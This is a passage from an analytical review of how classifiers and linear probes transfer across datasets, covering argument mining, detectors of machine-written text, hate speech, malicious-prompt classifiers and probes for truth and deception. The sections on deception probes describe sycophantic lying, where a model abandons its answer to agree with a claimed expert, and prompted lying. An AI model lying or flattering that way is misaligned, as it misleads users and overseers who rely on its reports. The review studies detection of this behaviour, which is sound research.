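The restricted model was much worse on UKP but slightly better on the more distant datasets, which suggests that the unrestricted model relied partly on words that are useful only in related debates. But the advantage on Wikipedia was 1.4 points, and both models were far below the one trained on the target data, so the restricted model had not learned the general property either. Some of its 14-point loss on UKP also came from losing legitimate evidence, because the three labels include which side a sentence is on, and words like "murder" or "uncomfortable" are good evidence of that.

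### Seventeen datasets, four models

Feger and colleagues reviewed 52 papers with argument datasets and kept 17 datasets, covering sources such as medical abstracts, presidential debates and tweets. From each they drew 1,700 sentences, half of them arguments, and used 1,020 for training, 340 for development (choosing settings) and 340 for testing, so that the datasets did not differ in training size or label proportions. They fine-tuned three widely used pretrained models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and a fourth, WRAP, which two of the researchers had previously developed for argument mining. WRAP had been further pretrained to group together texts that express inference or information in similar ways.

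For every pair of datasets, they reported the macro F1 of the best of the four models. The in-domain scores averaged 0.79. Of the cross-dataset scores, 97% fell below that average, 62% fell below 0.65 and 8% fell below 0.5, which is roughly what guessing would give.

The 97% figure makes transfer look worse than it is. On eight of the 17 datasets, even the best model trained on that dataset scored below 0.79, so a model that transferred perfectly to them would have counted as a failure. The target drop is more informative, and Feger and colleagues' leave-one-out experiment, with 16 training datasets each time, makes it possible to calculate. The table gives the best of the four scores in each setting, with the last column taken from their second test, described below:

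| Dataset | In-domain | Left out of training | Target drop | In-domain, function words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC (online debates) | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| ARGUMINSCI (computer graphics papers) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| AFS (online debates) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| ACQUA (comparisons on web pages) | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
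| TACO (tweets) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| PE (student essays) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| UKP (web pages) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| WEBIS (online debates) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| CE (Wikipedia) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| SCIARK (scientific papers) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| VACC (vaccination debates) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| WTP (Wikipedia talk pages) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
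| CMV (a Reddit forum) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| USELEC (presidential debates) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| IAM (various websites) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| FINARG (company earnings calls) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.69 |

The average target drop is 0.12 and the median is 0.08. Averaged over all the datasets, the best left-out model kept about 60% of the in-domain model's lead over guessing. Some of the smallest drops are on datasets such as FINARG, where the in-domain score is already low and has less room to fall.

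Training on 16 datasets clearly worked better than training on one. The four models averaged between 0.63 and 0.66, compared with 0.56 to 0.61 after training on one dataset, even though the single-dataset averages include the in-domain results. Feger and colleagues credit the mix of datasets, but the models also had sixteen times as many training sentences.

The largest drop is on AEC, whose labels depend on five expressions: "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". Models trained on AEC reached 0.96 in-domain but at most 0.63 on the other datasets, and models trained on the other 16 datasets scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on AEC. This is the clearest case of a model learning a dataset rather than what an argument is, though there was little else to learn from AEC because its labels are close to a keyword list.

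### The pairs that transferred well

Some pairs of datasets transferred much better. A model trained on VACC, which contains vaccination debates, scored 0.79 on CE, which is drawn from Wikipedia. That is slightly above the best in-domain score on VACC (0.78) and six points below the best on CE (0.85). A model trained on IAM scored 0.76 on CE, and one trained on SCIARK scored 0.82 on ABSTRCT, compared with 0.89 in-domain. SCIARK and ABSTRCT both draw on medical research, but training on UKP also led to scores above 0.75 on both ABSTRCT and CE, although UKP's definition and most of its text are quite different from those of ABSTRCT and CE.

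WRAP did best on TACO, often scoring above 0.8 after training on a different dataset. When TACO was the one dataset left out of training, WRAP scored 0.76 on it and the other models scored 0.55 to 0.65. However, two researchers helped build both WRAP and TACO, and the model and the dataset both use the distinction between inference and information. WRAP therefore had more in common with TACO than the other models did, so these scores are weaker evidence that it had learned what arguments are in general.

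Feger and colleagues chose each model's settings using development data from the target dataset, so the targets were not strictly unseen. They also reported the best of four models for each pair. Both choices make the successes look slightly better than they should, but they cannot explain the many low scores, which would presumably have been even lower otherwise.

### What happens without "because"?

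A transfer score doesn't show which words a model used, so Feger and colleagues ran a second test. They removed function words such as "the" and "against", discourse markers such as "because", and all punctuation. This cut about half the words in each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The models' scores should fall sharply if they recognise arguments by how they are put together, but change little if they rely on subject matter.

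This made little difference to three of the models. BERT's average over all pairs of datasets fell from 0.58 to 0.56 and DistilBERT's from 0.56 to 0.55, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. WRAP's fell from 0.61 to 0.56, the only significant drop. The researchers infer that the three standard models relied on shortcuts tied to content words, and that WRAP's extra pretraining had made it more sensitive to the structure of arguments.

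But these averages could not have fallen far. They include the 17 in-domain results, and without those BERT averaged only about 0.57 before the words were removed and 0.55 afterwards. Guessing gives about 0.50, so BERT lost more than a quarter of its small lead over guessing. A model that had learned nothing would also show no drop, because it would be guessing both times.

The in-domain results are better evidence because those scores started high. When function words were removed, the average score of the best model for each dataset fell from 0.79 to about 0.73. The average loss was about five points excluding AEC, where this removes most of the keywords, and the loss on UKP was one point. Content words alone are evidently enough to do well on most of these datasets.

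This still doesn't show that the content words are artefacts. One UKP argument begins with what a 2014 study found about the health of minimum-wage workers. "Study" and "found" remain after the removal, and both are good signs that a sentence presents evidence. Feger and colleagues acknowledge that implicit arguments, which have no marker such as "because", are likely to depend on content words. They assumed that such arguments were rare and did not test them separately.

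Function words carry information too. In Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' experiments, a model that saw only closed-class words had a macro F1 of 0.481 on UKP's three labels, compared with about a third for guessing. Function words and content words can both help to identify an argument, and much of the information they provide overlaps. A small drop in performance after removing one kind therefore doesn't show which kind a model relies on when it has both.

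Removing function words did slightly more damage to models trained on 16 datasets. WRAP's score fell by 0.04, BERT's and RoBERTa's by 0.03 each, and DistilBERT's by 0.01. All of these drops except DistilBERT's were significant. This fits the idea that varied training data makes topic words less useful, but these models also scored further above chance, so they had more to lose.

### One sentence, opposite labels

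A model can also fail on a new dataset because its annotators meant something else by "argument". Of the 17 datasets, 11 base their labels on claims, but some of their makers define a claim as any argumentative statement, others as a conclusion, and others as a stance. Among the other six, ACQUA counts a sentence as argumentative if it compares two things, such as two programming languages. In WEBIS, the label depends on which part of a debate page a passage comes from, and introductions count as non-arguments.

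Some of these definitions contradict one another. In UKP, a sentence that gives a reason is an argument, and a bare opinion is not. PE's definition is almost the reverse. Feger and colleagues count 2,093 arguments among PE's 7,051 sentences, close to the 2,108 sentences with claims that Daxenberger and colleagues found in the essays. The essays also contain 3,832 premises, so most sentences that only give a reason must count as non-arguments. A model that had learned UKP's definition perfectly would mislabel many of them.

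The leave-one-out results fit this explanation. The average target drop is 0.08 for the 11 claim-based datasets and 0.18 for the other six. Three of the four largest drops are on AEC, AFS and ACQUA, which don't have claim-based labels. Most of the training data had claim-based labels, so the models had more chance to learn that kind of definition. ARGUMINSCI is an exception, with claim-based labels and a drop of 0.25. However, it consists of computer graphics papers, which are unlike most of the other texts.

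Feger and colleagues see the errors as a further sign of conflicting definitions. Averaged over the models, 22% of all predictions were missed arguments and 13% were false alarms. Stab and colleagues found that models miss arguments whose connection to an unfamiliar topic is not explicit, which could also explain why missed arguments were more common.

The models learned a lot that was specific to each dataset, including the annotators' definitions as well as accidental cues, but part of what they learned carried over to other datasets. "Datasets, not arguments" is therefore too strong a description of these results. The 17-dataset comparison also can't show how much better the models would transfer if every dataset had used the same definition. UKP comes closest to such a test, and there the BERT model scored only about two points lower on new topics, although the topics were related and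 many of the model's most influential words were topic words.

### Results with large language models

Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) point out in *ArgBench* that Feger and colleagues did not test any large language models. Several recent studies have, but mostly in-domain. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to mark the claims and premises in raw text. On student essays it reached a macro F1 of 0.893, slightly above the human agreement score of 0.886, though a scoring method that allows for copying errors gave 0.845. It did far worse on informal web texts (0.562), even after training on them. The study also reports a cross-domain evaluation on three pooled datasets, but the model was trained on texts from all three, so no domain was unseen. Savingy and Yun (2025) report in *AMELIA* that one Llama model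 can learn several argument mining tasks together without getting worse at them. This shows that the model can handle many datasets, but not that it has found what they have in common.

Ajjour and colleagues ran a cross-dataset test. They fine-tuned eight open models on a large collection of argumentation tasks with one task held out, and compared them with models trained on that task. One held-out task was to divide web texts into argumentative and non-argumentative passages, with credit only for exact matches. Although the training data included the same task on three other datasets, all eight models did worse than when they were trained on the web texts. Mistral-22b's score, for example, was 0.167 instead of 0.270. GPT-4.1, which they did not fine-tune, scored 0.212, higher than any of the eight models trained on the other tasks.

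Transfer was much better for detecting ad hominem attacks, where Mistral-22b's score fell only from 0.912 to 0.890. People may agree more on what a personal attack is than on where an argument begins and ends. The training tasks also included fallacy datasets with ad hominem among their labels, so the model had been trained on much the same category.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested several large models on the UKP sentences with only a prompt. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 78.0% and a macro F1 of 0.773, averaged over four prompts. Its F1 is well above the 0.665 of the BERT model that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained on all eight topics, though the test samples were different. UKP has been available since 2018, so the large models may have been trained on it. If they were not, the score is good evidence that a model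 can recognise most of what UKP's annotators called arguments without learning from their labels.

The most common error among the models Pietroń and colleagues tested was calling a non-argument an argument. The fine-tuned models in the earlier studies made the opposite error on new data, classifying arguments as non-arguments. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that asking a model about arguments leads it to label other text as arguments. UKP's definition could also be responsible, because it excludes opinions without reasons, while in everyday English many people would call a sentence like "we should abolish the minimum wage" an argument against the minimum wage.

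## What has the comparison shown for other classifiers and for probes of internal states?

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a matter of fact, whereas people disagree about what counts as an argument or a coherent text. So when a detector of machine-written text does badly on new data, the cause is not a change in the label's definition.

### Detectors of machine-written text

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* compares two benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING. The researchers described each text by linguistic features such as its number of paragraphs, picked the 30 most useful features for each benchmark, and trained four standard classifiers on each. These are the F1 scores for the label "AI":

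| Classifier | PAN CLEF to PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

Classifiers trained on PAN CLEF lost between 19 and 30 points when tested on COLING, but none lost as much as half a point when trained on COLING and tested on PAN CLEF. The study offers two explanations for the difference: COLING's texts are more varied, and COLING is harder. The difference alone does not show that detectors learn about machine writing in general from COLING and artefacts from PAN CLEF.

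The target drops support the second explanation. On COLING, the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF were at most 11 points worse than the same type of classifier trained on COLING, and one was a point better. On PAN CLEF, the classifiers trained on COLING were 13 to 19 points worse than those trained on PAN CLEF. By this measure, classifiers transferred less well from COLING than from PAN CLEF, although artefacts may have inflated the in-domain scores on PAN CLEF.

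The classifiers trained on COLING also scored barely above a trivial baseline on COLING itself, so their scores couldn't fall much on other datasets. In a sample of 10,000 COLING test texts, 63% were machine-written, so a program that always answers "AI" would have an F1 of about 77. The random forest, the best classifier on COLING, labelled 74% of the human-written texts in this sample as AI. Its macro F1, which gives human-written texts equal weight, is only about 61. On PAN CLEF's validation set, always answering "AI" would give an F1 of 78, and three of the four COLING-trained classifiers scored within two points of that. They may still have learned something, since a classifier with fewer false alarms and more misses can have the same F1 as one that always answers "AI".

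The researchers used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. On PAN CLEF, the most important feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well the text compresses. Among the texts that the random forest classified correctly, the median number of paragraphs was one for machine-written texts and 17 for human-written texts. The human-written texts that it misclassified as AI also had a median of one. The researchers call paragraph count a formatting artefact.

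Part of the drop may simply reflect a difference in how one feature was scaled. The study defines part-of-speech diversity as an entropy, and reports averages of about 2.3 for PAN CLEF and 12.0 for COLING. An entropy of 12 would require at least 4,000 different parts of speech, so the two averages can't be on the same scale. If the classifiers received these values, part-of-speech diversity, the most important feature for those trained on PAN CLEF, was useless on COLING, whatever they had learned about machine writing.

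On a third dataset, Ghostbuster, the best single classifier trained on PAN CLEF averaged an F1 of 64.0, compared with 78.6 for the best one trained on COLING. Combining all four classifiers from each benchmark reversed the order, with 94.6 for PAN CLEF and 87.1 for COLING. Which benchmark generalises better evidently depends on the target dataset and the classifier.

### Hate speech

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reports that "football" and "commentator" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in a widely used hate speech dataset of tweets, because many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on sport. A classifier could learn these words and do well on held-out tweets from the same dataset.

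Poor transfer is still a common failure, according to *PersonaHate* (2026), and *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) says that progress on models for unseen domains has been limited. But transfer depends heavily on the choice of model. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) fine-tuned recent embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to detect hate speech that avoids slurs and open threats. The largest improvement over earlier systems was 1.1 percentage points within a dataset and 20.35 points across datasets. As with the coherence models trained on shuffled articles, systems with similar in-domain scores differed greatly in how well they transferred.

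The largest embedding model, NV-Embed, had its weights frozen and only a small classifier trained on top, yet it did better across datasets than a smaller model that was fully fine-tuned. This suggests that much of what transferred came from pretraining. But size alone did not ensure good transfer, since a generative model scored only 64.8% accuracy in one cross-dataset test and 71.7% in another.

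*PersonaHate* trained classifiers on text that language models wrote in the voices of many personas. The best of these classifiers had F1 scores above 70% on three of four benchmarks. The researchers infer that their data captures general patterns of hate speech and not only the quirks of the models that wrote it. Good results on HateBenchSet can't rule out such quirks, because language models wrote that benchmark too. The results on human-written text are better evidence, but 70% is not a high threshold. If half the texts in a dataset are hateful, labelling every text hateful gives an F1 of 67% for that label.

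These scores are also hard to compare because the datasets define hate differently. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) merged sixteen datasets by putting hate, offensiveness and abuse into one category, and warns readers to keep this simplification in mind when comparing results across datasets.

### Malicious prompts

Most studies of malicious prompts and of probes report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0 means the classifier separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in reverse. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC doesn't depend on the label proportions or on the threshold researchers choose between the labels.

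Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. The classifiers were linear probes, which add up a language model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt) using learned weights. The benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

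| Language model | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ordinary split makes all four look nearly perfect. One reason is that six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier can label these prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. But this can't be the only reason, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

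Harder test datasets don't explain the gap either. For six datasets, Fomin reports accuracy when the dataset's own training examples were included in training and when the whole dataset was left out. The difference, essentially a target drop, ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The two test samples came from the same dataset but were not identical.

Part of the AUC gap may come from the scoring. The leave-one-dataset-out AUC pools the outputs of 17 separately trained classifiers (Fomin merged two similar datasets), and the best threshold varied widely between them. Pooling such outputs can lower the AUC even if each classifier ranks its own test prompts well. However, leaving out only one dataset can make the test too easy. Accuracy on two datasets of harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left them out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing from training.

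Fomin next trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from using the model's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions hardly changed it. The safety classifier's weights also lay in the dataset-identifying directions far more than chance would predict (9.2% against 0.4%). Fomin takes this as evidence that the signals for dataset identity and safety partly overlap, but notes that it does not prove a causal link.

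Some overlap is unavoidable with this benchmark because 11 datasets contain only one label, so a direction that represents malice will also help to tell those datasets apart. The overlap explains why removing dataset identity can also remove useful information, but it doesn't show that the language model itself fails to separate the two signals. Removing dataset identity raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another.

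Removing those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. The table shows how each changed the overall leave-one-dataset-out result:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
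| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Switch off 22 features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. For the last one, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out some dataset cut its weight in the classifier by at least half. In Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

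### Probes for truth and deception

Researchers also use linear probes to check whether a language model represents a statement as true, regardless of its output. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the activations for true statements should lie further along it than those for false ones. A direction that works for every kind of statement would suggest that the model has a general representation of truth, whereas one that works only on the probe's training dataset might reflect topic or wording.

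The early results conflicted. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2023 study whose probes transferred to facts about new subjects, and a 2024 study in which similar probes lost about 20% of their accuracy on negated sentences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in the early layers of the network, where a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on similar facts but had an AUC of about 0 on their negations. The probe had presumably learned whether the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do, and ignored the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

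There is good evidence that some directions are fairly general. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in capable models, probes trained only on simple statements also worked on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

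But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. For the other, the researchers asked the model to play a dishonest person and labelled its true statements as lies, because they break the user's expectation. This second result partly reflects the definition of lying, since the labels reverse literal truth. A probe trained on them had an AUC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, which would have been about 0.72 with its labels reversed.

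Azizian and colleagues found much less transfer. They used seven datasets to study probes that predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but not between these and biology or mathematics, and most pairs of probes pointed in quite different directions. However, the correctness of a model's answer is a different property from the truth of a statement. A model may get an answer wrong without any internal sign that it is wrong.

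The two groups also disagree about what training on many datasets shows. Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains, and it did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. They conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on a single domain fail to find it. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than seven specialised ones. But adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about as well, which they take as a sign that the joint probe was combining separate directions.

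Both readings are possible because activation space has thousands of dimensions. If one direction separates true from false only in geography and another only in arithmetic, a probe that adds the two can work on both without any common representation of truth. Testing on a domain that was absent from training is a better way to decide between the readings. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on every dataset. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on all the domains they tested it on, and they warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

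Ying and colleagues also tried to change a smaller model's answers by shifting its activations along these directions. On average, the domain-specific directions slightly raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, and the general direction slightly lowered it. The general direction may therefore be useful for detecting falsehoods without being what the model uses to answer questions.

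A perfect transfer score can be weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended property. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on a small Qwen model using 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and got an AUC of 1.0 for every combination of training and test subject. But all the lies came from prompts that began by proposing a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt.

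*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates truth from cues of this kind with three tests in which the cue favours the false answer. In the first, a model must add two numbers and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracks obedience to instructions will score the wrong answer higher. In the second, the false answer is the more likely continuation, and in the third, it matches the private belief of a character the model is playing. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, but its designers knew about these cues when they built it, so it still needs testing on cues they did not anticipate.

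Two other studies also point to the limits of current detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a universal deception probe improved AUC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception could have improved it by at most 0.108, a ceiling because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. *Did you lie?* (Cooney and Africa, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 language models. All four were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models, but the researchers still conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

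### A probe for credible methods

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, use cross-domain transfer to argue for something more abstract than truth. They gave language models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a number, such as the prevalence of a disease. In some versions, one source describes a suitable statistical method. In others, it describes a method that doesn't fit the task but sounds technical. The researchers trained probes to distinguish the two in one scenario, then tested them in another. These are the AUCs:

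| Training scenario | Test scenario | Qwen 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Marketing | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Venture capital | Public health | 0.712 | 0.925 |
| Marketing | Venture capital | 0.977 | 0.836 |
| Marketing | Public health | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Public health | Venture capital | 0.578 | 0.828 |
| Public health | Marketing | 0.818 | 0.975 |

Any two scenarios shared at most 17.1% of the words in their unsuitable descriptions. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the probes transfer because of an abstract representation rather than shared vocabulary.

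The averages, 0.83 and 0.92, are high, but at the lowest score the probe ranked a suitable and an unsuitable description correctly only 58% of the time. The scores also come from the layer of the network where transfer was best, which inflates them in the same way as choosing a model's settings on the target domain.

A bigger problem is how few distinct texts there are. The thousands of prompts in each scenario vary the names, estimates and surrounding messages, but they use only one suitable description and one unsuitable one. The six transfer scores are therefore based on three pairs of texts. Any difference that has the same direction in all three pairs will transfer, whether or not it relates to the quality of the method. Even if the three probe directions were unrelated, all of them would agree on which side is "suitable" about one time in eight.

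Low word overlap rules out only one kind of shared cue. The three unsuitable descriptions each use a different econometrics term: heteroskedasticity, Hausman test and instrumental variables. Language models tend to represent terms from the same field similarly, so a probe that detected econometrics would transfer between the scenarios even if it did not represent whether a method suits its task.

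Pradhan and Goley checked some other explanations. The unsuitable descriptions were shorter in every scenario, and removing the direction associated with length lowered OLMo's average from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explains some of the transfer but not most of it. The density of technical terms can't explain the transfer, because the suitable description had more of them in public health and fewer in the other two scenarios. Probes also transferred well when the researchers removed the statistics from both descriptions, with averages of 0.88 and 0.89.

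A second probe in the same study distinguishes valid statistics from impossible ones, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample. Pradhan and Goley report that when the models were given a claim by itself, this probe transferred with an average "separability" of 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo. Separability is the AUC or one minus the AUC, whichever is larger, so it can never fall below 0.5. For both models, the probe trained on public health had an AUC of 0.00 on venture capital, meaning that it ranked every impossible statistic as more valid than every valid one, yet this counts as a separability of 1.00. The actual AUCs average about 0.40 for Qwen and 0.46 for OLMo, slightly worse than guessing. Pradhan and Goley attribute the reversal to different kinds of error, since the public health claim has an implausibly high correlation. That may be right, but the reversal means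 that the probe did not find a general direction for valid statistics.

The evidence for the first probe is better, because its direction is consistent across the scenarios and persists after controlling for length and jargon. It shows that the models' internal representations of the three unsuitable texts have something in common, but not that the shared feature is a judgement about methodology. To test whether it is, the researchers would need many independently written descriptions in each scenario, including econometric methods that suit the task and unsuitable methods from other fields.

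## When does a model transfer well without having learned the property?

If Pradhan and Goley's probe did respond to econometric terms, it transferred because all three scenarios contained them. A shortcut can transfer when the source and target share a cue, even if the cue weakens in the target, provided it weakens too little to lower the model's accuracy. A model can also do well on a domain missing from its fine-tuning data because its pretraining data covered that domain.

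### Artefacts that datasets share

Datasets for the same task often come from similar procedures, so they can have similar artefacts. In MultiNLI, for instance, the crowd workers' habits carried over to new genres. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, used datasets from different teams to ask whether the models that score best on unseen datasets also rely least on known shortcuts.

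Their task was extractive question answering, in which a model reads a passage and copies out the words that answer a question. They took ten models trained only on SQuAD, including five widely downloaded ones, and scored each on SQuAD's held-out questions and on five other datasets that earlier studies had used as unseen domains.

They then measured how much each model relied on five shortcuts. A model may prefer answers that appear near the question's words in the passage, contain words from the question, match the question's rarer words, or have a certain length. It may also pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person for a "who" question. Suppose a passage reads "Ada Lund founded the museum in 1902. Karl Holm ran it until the war." A model that picks the first person will answer "Who founded the museum?" correctly but get "Who ran the museum until the war?" wrong.

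For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's held-out questions into those that the shortcut answers correctly and those that it does not, and compared a model's accuracy on the two groups. They measured the model's reliance on the shortcut as the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. A model that scores 90% on the first and 81% on the second, for example, has a relative drop of 10%. This measure assumes that the two groups are otherwise about equally hard.

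This gave two kinds of ranking, one by test score and one by reliance on shortcuts. To compare them, Štefánik and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table gives tau between each test dataset's ranking and the average shortcut ranking. The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on shortcuts.

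| Dataset | Tau, when used as a test | Average relative drop of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-domain) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.70 means that about 38 pairs are in the same order in both rankings, and a tau of 0.09 means that only about 25 are. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would often give a tau of 0.25 by chance, so a researcher could learn almost nothing about these shortcuts from scores on SearchQA or NaturalQuestions, and far more from the ordinary in-domain test.

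Three of the unseen datasets matched the shortcut ranking slightly better than the in-domain test did, but this is weak evidence that they are better tests. The difference between SQuAD and NewsQA is about one pair of models, and the difference between SQuAD and TriviaQA is two or three. On the other hand, the in-domain test had an advantage, because the researchers used the same SQuAD questions to measure how much the models relied on shortcuts.

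A poorly chosen test dataset can lead to picking the wrong model. T5-Large came first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average relative drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the model that relied least on shortcuts. The difference is only about one percentage point, so choosing T5-Large would have been a small mistake here.

The last column of the table shows why a shortcut might survive a change of dataset. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA relied significantly on three of the seven shortcuts the researchers inspected, and those trained on NewsQA relied significantly on four. The researchers conclude that the datasets share the same types of shortcut, so relying on one could raise a model's score on an unseen dataset.

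The 15% and 16% figures may be too high, though. They were measured on SQuAD, an unfamiliar domain for these models, and that unfamiliarity may increase a model's losses on hard questions.

Shared shortcuts also don't explain which datasets made poor tests. The model trained on TriviaQA was among the most reliant on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test. NaturalQuestions was the worst test, although a model trained on it relied on shortcuts no more than one trained on SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues suspect formatting is the cause, since SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references. Scores on these two datasets may therefore depend largely on how well a model handles the format, and little on shortcuts or the ability to answer questions.

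One result does fit the idea of a shared artefact. Models that did better on NaturalQuestions tended to rely more on answer length (τ = −0.47). But the study tested 25 combinations of dataset and shortcut, so this result may be due to chance. It also covered only shortcuts that researchers already knew about.

### When the cue changes too little

Researchers can find out whether a target domain can expose a shortcut by testing many models on it and comparing their scores. Miller, Taori and colleagues did this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 image classifiers, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's in-domain accuracy against its accuracy in another domain. For many pairs of domains, the points lay close to a straight line.

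For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, in-domain accuracy accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Before fitting the lines, the researchers stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Different settings, longer training or more training data moved a model along the same line.

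A model on such a line can still lose a lot of accuracy in the new domain, because the line only means that models that do better in the source also do better in the target. No such line appeared for tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data, where models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They argue that these benchmarks cannot be used to detect harmful shortcuts, while some other researchers took the pattern as a sign that such shortcuts are rare in practice.

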